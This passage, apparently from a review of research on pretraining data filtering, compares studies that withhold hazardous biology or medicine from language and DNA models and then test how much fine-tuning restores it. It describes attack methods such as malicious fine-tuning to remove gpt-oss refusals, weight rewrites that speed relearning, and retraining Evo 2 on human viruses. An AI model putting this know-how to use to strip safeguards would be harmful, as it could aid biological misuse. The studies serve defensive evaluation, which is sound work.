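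Circuit breaking partly compensates for the limits of filtering, because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when the prompt included the abstract. The combination was also a stronger defence than filtering alone when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers. No defence the researchers tested withstood combined attacks.

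The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could deploy a filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it has vetted.

### An attempt to teach false biology

Pretraining a model on false information about biothreats might slow a fine-tuner down more than leaving the information out. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite WMDP's hazardous papers in two ways and added the results to the last phase of pretraining. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other replaced so much of the content with school-level cell biology that the text made little sense.

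The false papers slightly slowed the recovery of multiple-choice scores during fine-tuning. In the other tests they gave no benefit, and they often raised the filtered model's scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. They also note that the papers were rewritten separately, so the false claims probably didn't form a coherent belief.

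The second explanation fits how next-token prediction works. If 100 false papers give 100 different wrong values for the same quantity, each value gains only about 1% of the probability, and none becomes likely enough to compete with the true value once fine-tuning introduces it. False papers that all agreed might work better, but somebody would have to write a consistent alternative to a whole field and keep it from misleading honest users.

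### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They pretrained pairs of models, one with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one with that text filtered out. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the margin over random guessing. Scores in general knowledge, code, prose and harmless chemistry and biology did not drop significantly, but the mathematics results were too noisy to tell whether those scores fell.

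By the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46% of the margin on the full set of biology questions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the subjects and models differ.

The Anthropic team compared several ways of recognising hazardous text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, was the most accurate on test documents the team had generated, scoring 0.96 out of 1. It was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the team used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. When they had Claude double-check the documents the small model flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. The team suggests that real web pages differ too much from the generated examples. A developer who judges a filter only by its accuracy on sample documents could therefore choose the wrong one.

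O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, calls Anthropic's results similar to his own, and they are similar in the effect on knowledge and the small loss of general ability. But the Anthropic team didn't fine-tune its filtered models on hazardous text, leaving that to later work, so the experiment doesn't replicate his finding about tamper resistance.

### Equivalent models that learn at different speeds

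The most direct challenge to that finding is *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026). Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs, but gradient descent may learn quickly from one set and slowly from another. The team converted EleutherAI's released models into versions with different weights but the same outputs, then fine-tuned all of them for 293 updates on WMDP's biology material. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

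| Model | Training items | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, faster version | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower version | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The conversion takes little compute and needs no data. It let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training items, and it made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once a comparison accounts for such differences.

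The held-out items support a weaker conclusion. They are the better test of whether a model has gained knowledge beyond its training items, and on them the faster filtered model still trailed by six points, down from almost 15. The remaining gap could be real or due to chance, because there were so few runs and scores varied by several points between them. The comparison is also uneven, since it sets a sped-up filtered model against an unfiltered one in its original form, while an attacker would use the fastest version of either. The slower unfiltered model offers no real protection, because an attacker could convert it back.

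The experiment covers only 293 updates with plain gradient descent, while O'Brien and colleagues trained for up to 10,000. Other optimisers may also respond differently to the conversion. The experiment does show that the number of steps an attack takes is an unreliable measure of how much knowledge a model lacks. The result for Wikipedia text still holds, because a model can't learn virology from articles about other things, however fast it learns.

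Rosati and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for caution. If a filter removes every document in a hazardous set $D_H$, drawn independently of the rest of the corpus, the trained weights $\Theta$ satisfy

$$I(D_H;\, \Theta) = 0$$

so they reveal nothing about that particular set. This sounds like the standard for complete removal that Deeb and Roger proposed, but it says nothing about how much the remaining text teaches about the same subject. Nor does it limit how fast the model could learn the rest. Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose outputs carry no information about the right answers, but which learns them in a single update because its earlier layers already compute the right features. A filtered language model is a milder case, with features that come from ordinary biology.

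### Larger models and harder tests

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size. The unfiltered model got 53% of the full set of biology questions right, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text, got 72%. It is uncertain whether filtering would work as well on a stronger model, and there are arguments on both sides.

A larger model learns more from the same documents, so removing them may reduce its capabilities more. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), found this pattern in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. But a larger model may also learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, and may need less fine-tuning to learn the rest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether larger and more efficient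 learners need more extensive filtering. It also cites evidence that language models can combine related information from across the corpus to infer facts that no document states.

The same filter leaves more hazardous text in a larger corpus. The keyword list caught 98.2% of hazardous documents in its test set. If it missed the other 1.8% in a corpus 30 times as large with the same share of hazardous text, the large model would be trained on 54% as many hazardous documents as the small unfiltered model was. The keyword list and the classifier were also built from English text, and most large corpora contain many languages.

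*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) pretrains models of several sizes on protein sequences instead of prose, with different amounts of filtering, and measures how much compute fine-tuning needs to restore the lost ability. The same comparison is still needed for models trained on prose, because an attack that takes 0.2% of pretraining compute requires far less compute for a small model than for one that cost a hundred million dollars to train.

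The questions also test only facts, and a model could know them all without being able to plan an experiment or find out why one had failed. The filter's keywords came from the same collection of papers as the questions. A score near chance on the cloze test is good evidence that the filter removed the knowledge in that collection, but much weaker evidence that it removed dangerous biology that WMDP leaves out, either by oversight or because it was judged too sensitive to publish.

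## Removing tokens and suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering whole documents removes harmless text that appears alongside hazardous text and keeps hazardous passages in documents that look harmless overall. Researchers have since tried filtering individual tokens, confining what the model learns about a subject to weights that the developer deletes before release, and training the model during pretraining to suppress knowledge of a subject. How well these methods resist fine-tuning depends heavily on what researchers measure, because a model can quickly regain the ability to predict medical prose without regaining much medical knowledge.

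### Short passages in harmless documents

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could produce basic French with the right prompt, even though its training data consisted of English web pages, only a few of which contained a short French quotation. Rathi and Radford use this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to explain why deleting documents may not be enough. A document filter would have had to delete every English page containing a French phrase to keep French out of GPT-2.

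Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because tests of those abilities only work on larger models than they could afford to train. Medical text is spread thinly across their corpus of educational web pages, FineWeb-Edu, and only about 23% of the documents contain no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter would therefore delete about as much non-medical text as medical text, and would still leave some medical tokens in more than half of the corpus's documents.

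### Labelling and hiding tokens

Filtering tokens requires a label for each one. Rathi and Radford got these labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each responding to a narrow kind of text. They used one built for Google's Gemma 2 9B and had other language models describe its features and pick out the medical ones, which left about 600. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features. It also counts if it is next to a medical token and activates at least one of them, even weakly, so the label spreads to whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".

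The researchers trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens because running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute. The classifier reads text in both directions because "virus" can mean a disease or a malicious program, and the words that show which meaning applies may come later. On web pages, it scored 0.894 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed tokens and false alarms.

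The simpler way to use the labels is loss masking, which changes the pretraining objective to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_h m_h \log \pi(y_h \mid y_1, \dots, y_{h-1})$$

where $m_h$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads medical tokens as context but never practises predicting them. It may still learn something about a medical word from its effect on the words that follow. Token removal prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a placeholder, at the price of gaps in the text.

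### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on unfiltered, document-filtered and token-filtered text. They measured each filter's effect by calculating how much compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical papers as well as the filtered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute for token removal and about 1/30 for document filtering.

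These factors are large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If an unfiltered model's loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is its compute, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{filtered}}}{L_{\text{unfiltered}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.05, an invented but plausible value, a loss 19% above the unfiltered model's would mean a slowdown by a factor of about 30, and a loss 56% above it would mean a factor of about 7,000.

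The figure can also be expressed as a model size. When developers increase parameters and training text together, 1/7,000 of the compute is enough to train a model with about 22 million parameters. This is smaller than any model in the main series, so the figure probably depends on extrapolating the unfiltered curve beyond its measured range. The equivalent for document filtering is a model with about 330 million parameters, which is well inside that range.

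Both filters had a larger effect on larger models, because medical loss fell more slowly with compute when the corpus was filtered. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models.

Other tests also showed a large loss of medical ability. After training in the multiple-choice format, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Outside medicine, they scored about as well as the unfiltered model, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. When the researchers asked common health questions without answer options, token filtering cut a judge model's correctness ratings by a factor of at least ten. One model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Document filtering had a milder effect.

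The results depend on accurate labels and on starting the filter early in pretraining. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove far more text, but then needs a larger model to recover what the filter wrongly removed. Starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective.

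### Fine-tuning and refusals after token filtering

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, an archive of biomedical research, until each predicted held-out medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. They also did this with an unfiltered model to which they had applied RMU, an unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The RMU model started with by far the highest loss, but most of its gap from the other models disappeared within a few updates.

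*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites this work among the evidence that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute. But the measured advantage over RMU is one order of magnitude for token removal and far less for document filtering. For all the methods, restoring larger models also took a smaller share of their pretraining compute, and this share fell fastest for RMU.

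Filtering may make it harder for a model to recognise and refuse questions about the removed subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health ones.

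They attribute this to the sharp contrast that token removal leaves between words the model has trained on and words it hasn't. That contrast gives only coarse control. Simple classifiers that read the activity of small token-filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make such a model refuse questions on one withheld subject but attempt those on another. Fine-tuning can remove these refusals as easily as any others, but the model would still have little medical knowledge.

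### Confining a subject to removable weights

A token filter can't act on hazardous text that its classifier misses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a method that is meant to contain that text as well. The model trains on the unwanted subject, but only certain weights are allowed to learn from it, and the developer deletes those weights before release.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). The method reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and treats training text in one of three ways.

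| Training text | Weights used to read it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |

The method in the last row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. After pretraining, the developer sets those weights to zero.

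Reserving weights for unwanted text also helps when some of that text is unlabelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned from labelled examples, they also help predict similar unlabelled text. This reduces the prediction error on that text, so the other weights learn less from it. The effect disappeared in a comparison method where labelled and unlabelled text never used the same module, which supports this explanation. Shilov and colleagues also found direct evidence in the gradients, since unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved weights.

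Cloud and colleagues first tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with trees and forests as the unwanted subject. When some of the stories about that subject were unlabeled, gradient routing removed it better than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories, but it made the model worse at other stories. When every story was labeled correctly, filtering was more durable.

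They also tried to remove virology from a 0.7-billion-parameter model by routing just 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved weights hurt the model's performance slightly more on ordinary text than on virology. They then repaired the model with brief training on ordinary text and retrained it on two hazardous papers. Its loss on such papers was still 0.18 nats above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The difference was nearly as large when they left the 20 words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

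Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels more precisely, using a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, this share is 100% by definition, because the model trains on all the text the filter misses. With deletion, the share fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but that range is too small to support confident predictions about large models.

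In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using the site's topic labels. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each method's loss. Negative values mean the method improved on the unfiltered model, because filtering left more of a fixed training budget for other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
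|---|---|---|---|
| Delete biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Also delete the neighbouring subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter. It performed worse than the lighter filter on those subjects and required some extra compute for everything else. In Rathi and Radford's terms, 95% is a 20-fold slowdown and 99% is a 100-fold slowdown.

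SGTM did not make the model clearly harder to retrain than filtering did. The SGTM model needed 92 million biology tokens to return to the unfiltered model's loss on biology, compared with 85 million for the model trained with the lighter filter, 92 million for the one trained with the stricter filter and 13 million after RMU. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered models that were equally good at general text, the SGTM model took about as long to retrain as the one trained with the lighter filter. The reason to choose SGTM over filtering is therefore how it handles label errors.

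The method could also give a developer two models from one pretraining run, an intact one for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. In the main experiment, the intact model learned biology only as well as a model trained with 85% less compute. A looser version cut this loss to 30%, but deletion then removed less biology, equivalent to an 88% loss of compute. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules attached to a common core, so that one model can replace five separately filtered ones. For an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the modules first and keep the full version secret.

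*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the largest tests of gradient routing so far, using models of 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning. The experiments added small modules to already trained models and kept the other weights fixed, so they don't show whether the method would work for pretraining at that size.

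### Training against medicine while pretraining continues

A filter normally discards the text it removes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of that text as a negative example. Their model trains normally on a filtered corpus, but after every 50 ordinary updates it receives one update that makes medical text less likely. In simplified form, that update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; B_F)$$

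where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ is the prediction loss on a batch $B_F$ of medical documents, $\eta$ is the ordinary learning rate and $c$ sets the strength, which is 3 or 5 in the main experiments. An ordinary update has a minus sign and lowers the loss. This one is gradient ascent and raises it. It adds about 2% to the compute while it runs.

Filtering and suppression need different classifier thresholds. The filter removes a fifth of the corpus, including 99% of medical documents, although fewer than half of the documents it removes are medical. For suppression, Glarou and Jaggi use only the 5% of the corpus that the classifier scores as most medical. Of the documents in this set, 94% are medical. They use the stricter threshold because a harmless document in the set would train the model against something useful.

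They also keep separate records of past gradients for the two kinds of update, since modern optimisers use these records to set the size and direction of each step. With a shared record, the model seemed to forget far more medicine, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished in the first few fine-tuning updates, and the model also became much worse at biology. Here too, a poor score before fine-tuning was little evidence of resistance to relearning.

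The main test follows Rathi and Radford and counts the PubMed tokens a filtered model needs in fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text. The table gives results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The middle columns show how far each model's loss exceeded the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning, in nats per token. For questions, the loss is measured on the correct answer.

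| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | PubMed tokens to regain the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the attack took about 20 times as many resources as with document filtering and nine times as many as with token filtering. The advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3-fold at 113 million parameters to 14-fold at 521 million, though the researchers used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model.

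The effect of suppression depended mostly on its timing. Gradient ascent on a finished 521-million-parameter model increased the effort needed for the attack by only 6%. Suppression that began 60% of the way through pretraining was somewhat more resistant than suppression from the start, with a ratio of 16 instead of 14, but did more damage to biology knowledge. Starting filtering late, by contrast, only weakens its effect.

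Glarou and Jaggi don't know why suppression slows relearning. The model may contain less medical knowledge, or its weights may be arranged in a way that makes medicine slow to learn. The second would be worse for a defender, because an attacker might be able to undo it. Rosati and colleagues found that an attacker can rewrite a model's weights so that it learns faster while its outputs stay the same, but nobody has tried this on a suppressed model.

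The attack is still tiny in absolute terms. Training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes roughly a minute on one modern GPU, and the text is equal to 0.01% of the number of tokens used in pretraining.

### How so few tokens can undo so much filtering

Filtering can set a model back by a factor of 30 or even 7,000 in pretraining compute, yet a fine-tuner can make up the difference with 100,000 or 230,000 tokens. This is possible partly because the slowdown measures how much ordinary pretraining would give the same medical loss, and ordinary pretraining uses most of its compute on other subjects. A fine-tuner uses every token on medicine and starts from a model that already has the general background, so they don't need to match that compute.

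The increase in loss from document filtering was also small. At 1.03 billion parameters, it was 0.21 nats per token on PubMed text, and fine-tuning erased it in two or three updates.

A filtered model can close the gap in loss without learning medicine. The unfiltered model learned its medicine mostly from educational web pages, so it isn't especially good at predicting the layout and stock phrases of research papers. A filtered model that trains on PubMed learns to predict these, and the improvement can offset the higher loss from the facts it lacks. For example, suppose one token in 20 states a fact that the filtered model doesn't know, and its loss on each of these tokens is 3 nats higher. Its average loss is then 0.15 nats higher. If learning the style of research papers lowers its loss by 0.16 nats on each of the other 19 tokens, the average returns to about the unfiltered level, even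 though the model has learned none of the missing facts.

Glarou and Jaggi provide evidence that something like this happened. They stopped fine-tuning each model when it matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, then tested it on medical questions. The table gives the results at 521 million parameters, again in nats per token above the unfiltered model.

| Method | Medical questions before fine-tuning | PubMed tokens used | Medical questions when PubMed loss is regained |
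|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | 0.12 million | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | 0.18 million | +2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | 0.16 million | +1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +5.33 | 1.58 million | +2.32 |

The document-filtered model had caught up on medical prose but was no better at medical questions. The remaining gap of 1.54 nats per token makes a five-token answer about 2,200 times less likely than under the unfiltered model. A little of this gap may reflect a change of format, since training on papers also made the models slightly worse at questions outside medicine, but that effect was only 0.09 nats for the document-filtered model. The model's coverage of medical answers was still poor after its average loss had recovered.

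The amount of text supports the same conclusion. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, too short to contain the medical knowledge in the billions of tokens that the filter removed. The RMU row differs because that model already had some medical knowledge that RMU had hidden. Fine-tuning restored its performance only to that of the document-filtered model the researchers had applied RMU to.

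In the table, the suppressed and token-filtered models were equally bad at medical questions once each had regained the PubMed loss, although the suppressed model had used almost nine times as much text. In longer attacks, which used up to 16 million tokens at the largest model size, the suppressed model ended up worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model but level with the token-filtered one. Suppression therefore added a delay over token filtering, but a moderately persistent fine-tuner could outlast it.

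### Style, facts and skill

The same confusion explains most of the disagreement between studies about how much fine-tuning a filtered model can withstand. The table compares document filtering in three of these studies, including *Deep Ignorance*, which removed text on biological threats.

| Study | Parameters | What the fine-tuner had to regain | Tokens needed | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
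| *DETER* | 1.03 billion | Loss on PubMed papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | 254 million | Loss on Wikipedia biology | 85 to 92 million | about 2% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Scores on biothreat questions | over 305 million | over 0.06% |

The first two studies both measure loss, but their results differ by a factor of almost a thousand. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, and the filtered model had already learned Wikipedia's style from other articles. Fine-tuning could therefore gain almost nothing from style, so most of the improvement had to come from learning biology. The 85 million tokens for the lighter filter are about 60% of all the biology text in that corpus. Batch size also explains some of the difference, because each update in Shilov and colleagues' attack used about six times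 as much target text as an update in *DETER*.

The questions in *Deep Ignorance* require particular facts, so a model that has only learned to write like a virologist doesn't score any better. That is why a filtered model could still be behind after 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and catch up after 0.1 million in *DETER*. The results are compatible, but a developer who quotes one without saying what was measured could make the same filter look nearly useless or very strong.

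Style, facts and skill therefore need separate tests. Once fine-tuning has begun, loss on text from the subject mostly captures style and vocabulary. Shilov and colleagues partly correct for vocabulary by letting every model adjust the overall probability of each word before they measure its loss. Questions whose answers aren't in the fine-tuning text are a better test of facts. None of these experiments tested skill, meaning the use of facts together to carry out a task. The open-ended health questions that Rathi and Radford used came closest, but they require little more than an accurate explanation.

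The distinction between knowledge and ability matters because filters select text by subject. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier detects medical knowledge, while the text that builds an ability may not look medical. For example, a model could learn to plan experiments from text about materials science or cooking. Much of the text a filter removes may also contribute nothing to the ability a developer is worried about.

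### Medicine as a stand-in, and the cost to biology

Medicine is a convenient test subject because small models learn a measurable amount of it, and the definition in these experiments includes virology and immunology, which matter for biological weapons. Its distinctive vocabulary also makes its tokens easy to label, an advantage other dangerous subjects lack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of hacking and defending computers, which rely on much the same knowledge, and treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit one without the other.

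Medical text makes up a substantial part of FineWeb-Edu, while knowledge specific to weapons is rare in any corpus. This rarity could help a defender, since the unfiltered model would know less to begin with and a fine-tuner would have trouble finding good text. It could also make filtering harder, because a classifier has few examples to learn from and a handful of missed documents may hold much of the relevant knowledge.

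These methods also damage knowledge of biology, a subject close to medicine. In the 1.03-billion-parameter results, token filtering and document filtering each raised the loss on medical questions about three times as much as on biology questions. Token filtering removed more medical knowledge than document filtering but was no more selective on this test. Rathi and Radford had found it clearly more selective when they measured loss on medical and biological papers. Suppression was more selective than either on the questions, raising the loss seven times as much for medicine as for biology. It still made the correct biology answers less likely, by a factor of about 1.8 per token.

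Some of this damage is unavoidable. A model that has never read about immunology will be worse at cell biology. Cloud and colleagues point out that removing a skill may necessarily harm other abilities entangled with it, and argue only that gradient routing could reduce that harm.

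## Two released models with withheld training data: gpt-oss and Evo 2

Most of the filtered models described so far were built to study filtering. Two developers have also filtered the training data of models meant for general use and then published the weights. OpenAI removed hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss, a language model. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA. Researchers have tested how much fine-tuning can restore in both models. Filtering looks more effective in gpt-oss, partly because OpenAI did not fine-tune it on the kind of data that had been removed, whereas the people who fine-tuned Evo 2 did.

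### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two versions, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining corpus with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Later training taught the model to refuse unsafe requests.

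Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence of a model's risk when anyone can retrain it, so before release Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used further reinforcement learning on OpenAI's own systems, and the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

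Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had rated its closed model o3 below that level, so Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their baseline.

### Refusals, browsing and biology

Reinforcement learning brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without lowering its general scores. On long-form questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused every time, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had added training data to address this weakness.

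The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers tend to leave out, and below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was usually the strongest open model. But when gpt-oss had neither browsing nor malicious fine-tuning, another open model scored close to it on most of the tests.

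Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, which the model could already do and which fine-tuning trained it to do better. Like a passage in the prompt, a browser can supply facts that a filter removed, if they are online. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning restored filtered knowledge to the weights.

In cybersecurity, neither source of improvement was available, because the model had never refused the tests and browsing seldom helped. Even after training with a browser, it didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. The main test used hacking-competition puzzles that require finding a hidden string. Fine-tuning raised the score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. No model, including o3, succeeded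 on simulated computer networks without hints. gpt-oss mostly failed at general skills, such as managing its time, using its tools and persisting with a promising approach.

### Why the result is a lower bound

Let $s(a)$ be the score that the model reaches when someone fine-tunes and uses it in way $a$. Wallace and colleagues measured the highest score among the ways they tried, and

$$\max_{a\,\in\,\text{tried}} s(a) \;\le\; \max_{a\,\in\,\text{possible}} s(a)$$

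A score therefore proves that at least that much capability is within reach, but a low score does not rule out more. The testers were skilled and well funded, which makes this lower bound more informative than most. They say it may still fall short of the maximum because their training sets were small and covered the relevant skills incompletely, and because they gave the model only basic tools.

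OpenAI also did not train the model on the documents that its filter had removed, and it acknowledges that doing so might have produced further gains. The lack of this test is the biggest gap in the evidence for judging the filter. OpenAI was better placed than any outsider to run it, because it knew what the filter had removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on hazardous papers raised the filtered models' scores.

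A comparison with OpenAI's o4-mini gives indirect evidence about the data's effect. OpenAI had not halved o4-mini's biology data as it had for gpt-oss, and the models do about equally well on general tests. After the team trained o4-mini to stop refusing, the two models also did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues therefore suggest that further pretraining on biology might not quickly improve gpt-oss much. The similar biology scores are unsurprising, though, because halving the examples of a behaviour may only halve its probability. That would double the search needed to find the behaviour, but would be hard to see in a test score. Removing a subject altogether could have a much larger effect, which this comparison can't isolate.

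The team also tried using more computation on each question. In biology, they ran several copies of the model and took the most common answer, which did not help because voting can't select a correct answer that the model rarely gives. Best-of-N can, if there is a reliable way to identify the correct answer. The hacking puzzles provide one, since the hidden string is either right or wrong. Extrapolating from their results, Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles within 367 attempts each. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

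The comparison with other open models has the opposite weakness. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

### How newer models change the comparison

The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Stronger open models have come out since, and someone choosing a model to misuse today would probably start from one of those. gpt-oss itself therefore adds less risk than it did in August 2025, while the risk from open-weight models as a group has grown.

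Wallace and colleagues warn about judging each release only by the extra risk it adds. If every new open model scores two points above the best existing one, no single release looks important, but ten of them raise the level by 20 points. They recommend judging absolute risk as well, and expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

Newer models also make the 2025 scores a less reliable estimate for gpt-oss, because a fine-tuner can now have a stronger model write demonstrations for it. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions has taught other models to solve problems that reinforcement learning alone did not. Wallace and colleagues tried demonstrations from a precursor of o3 in cybersecurity and saw almost no benefit, but that precursor was little better than gpt-oss at the hardest tasks. Removing refusals also now takes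 few resources, as *Bait* showed with the smaller gpt-oss model.

### A genome model without human viruses

Evo 2 works like a language model whose tokens are the letters of DNA. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans (Arc Institute, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, 2025). It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease, and it can write new sequences.

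Evo 2's training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants. The developers wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate or design viruses that are dangerous to people. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports that the model was later fine-tuned to design a small bacteriophage, and that 16 of 285 designs worked in the laboratory.

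The developers released the weights, code and training data, so the exclusion had to work against anyone who downloaded the model and obtained the missing genomes.

### What came back, and how well it transferred

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on genomes from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. They withheld all their code and some details of their methods because of the risk of misuse.

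Black and colleagues first measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that assigns equal probability to the four DNA letters has a perplexity of 4, and one that always predicts the next letter correctly with complete certainty has a perplexity of 1. The table gives medians for their three versions. For the comparison in the second row, they fine-tuned the model on bacteriophages instead.

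| Version of Evo 2 | Viruses used in fine-tuning | 12 unseen human viruses |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
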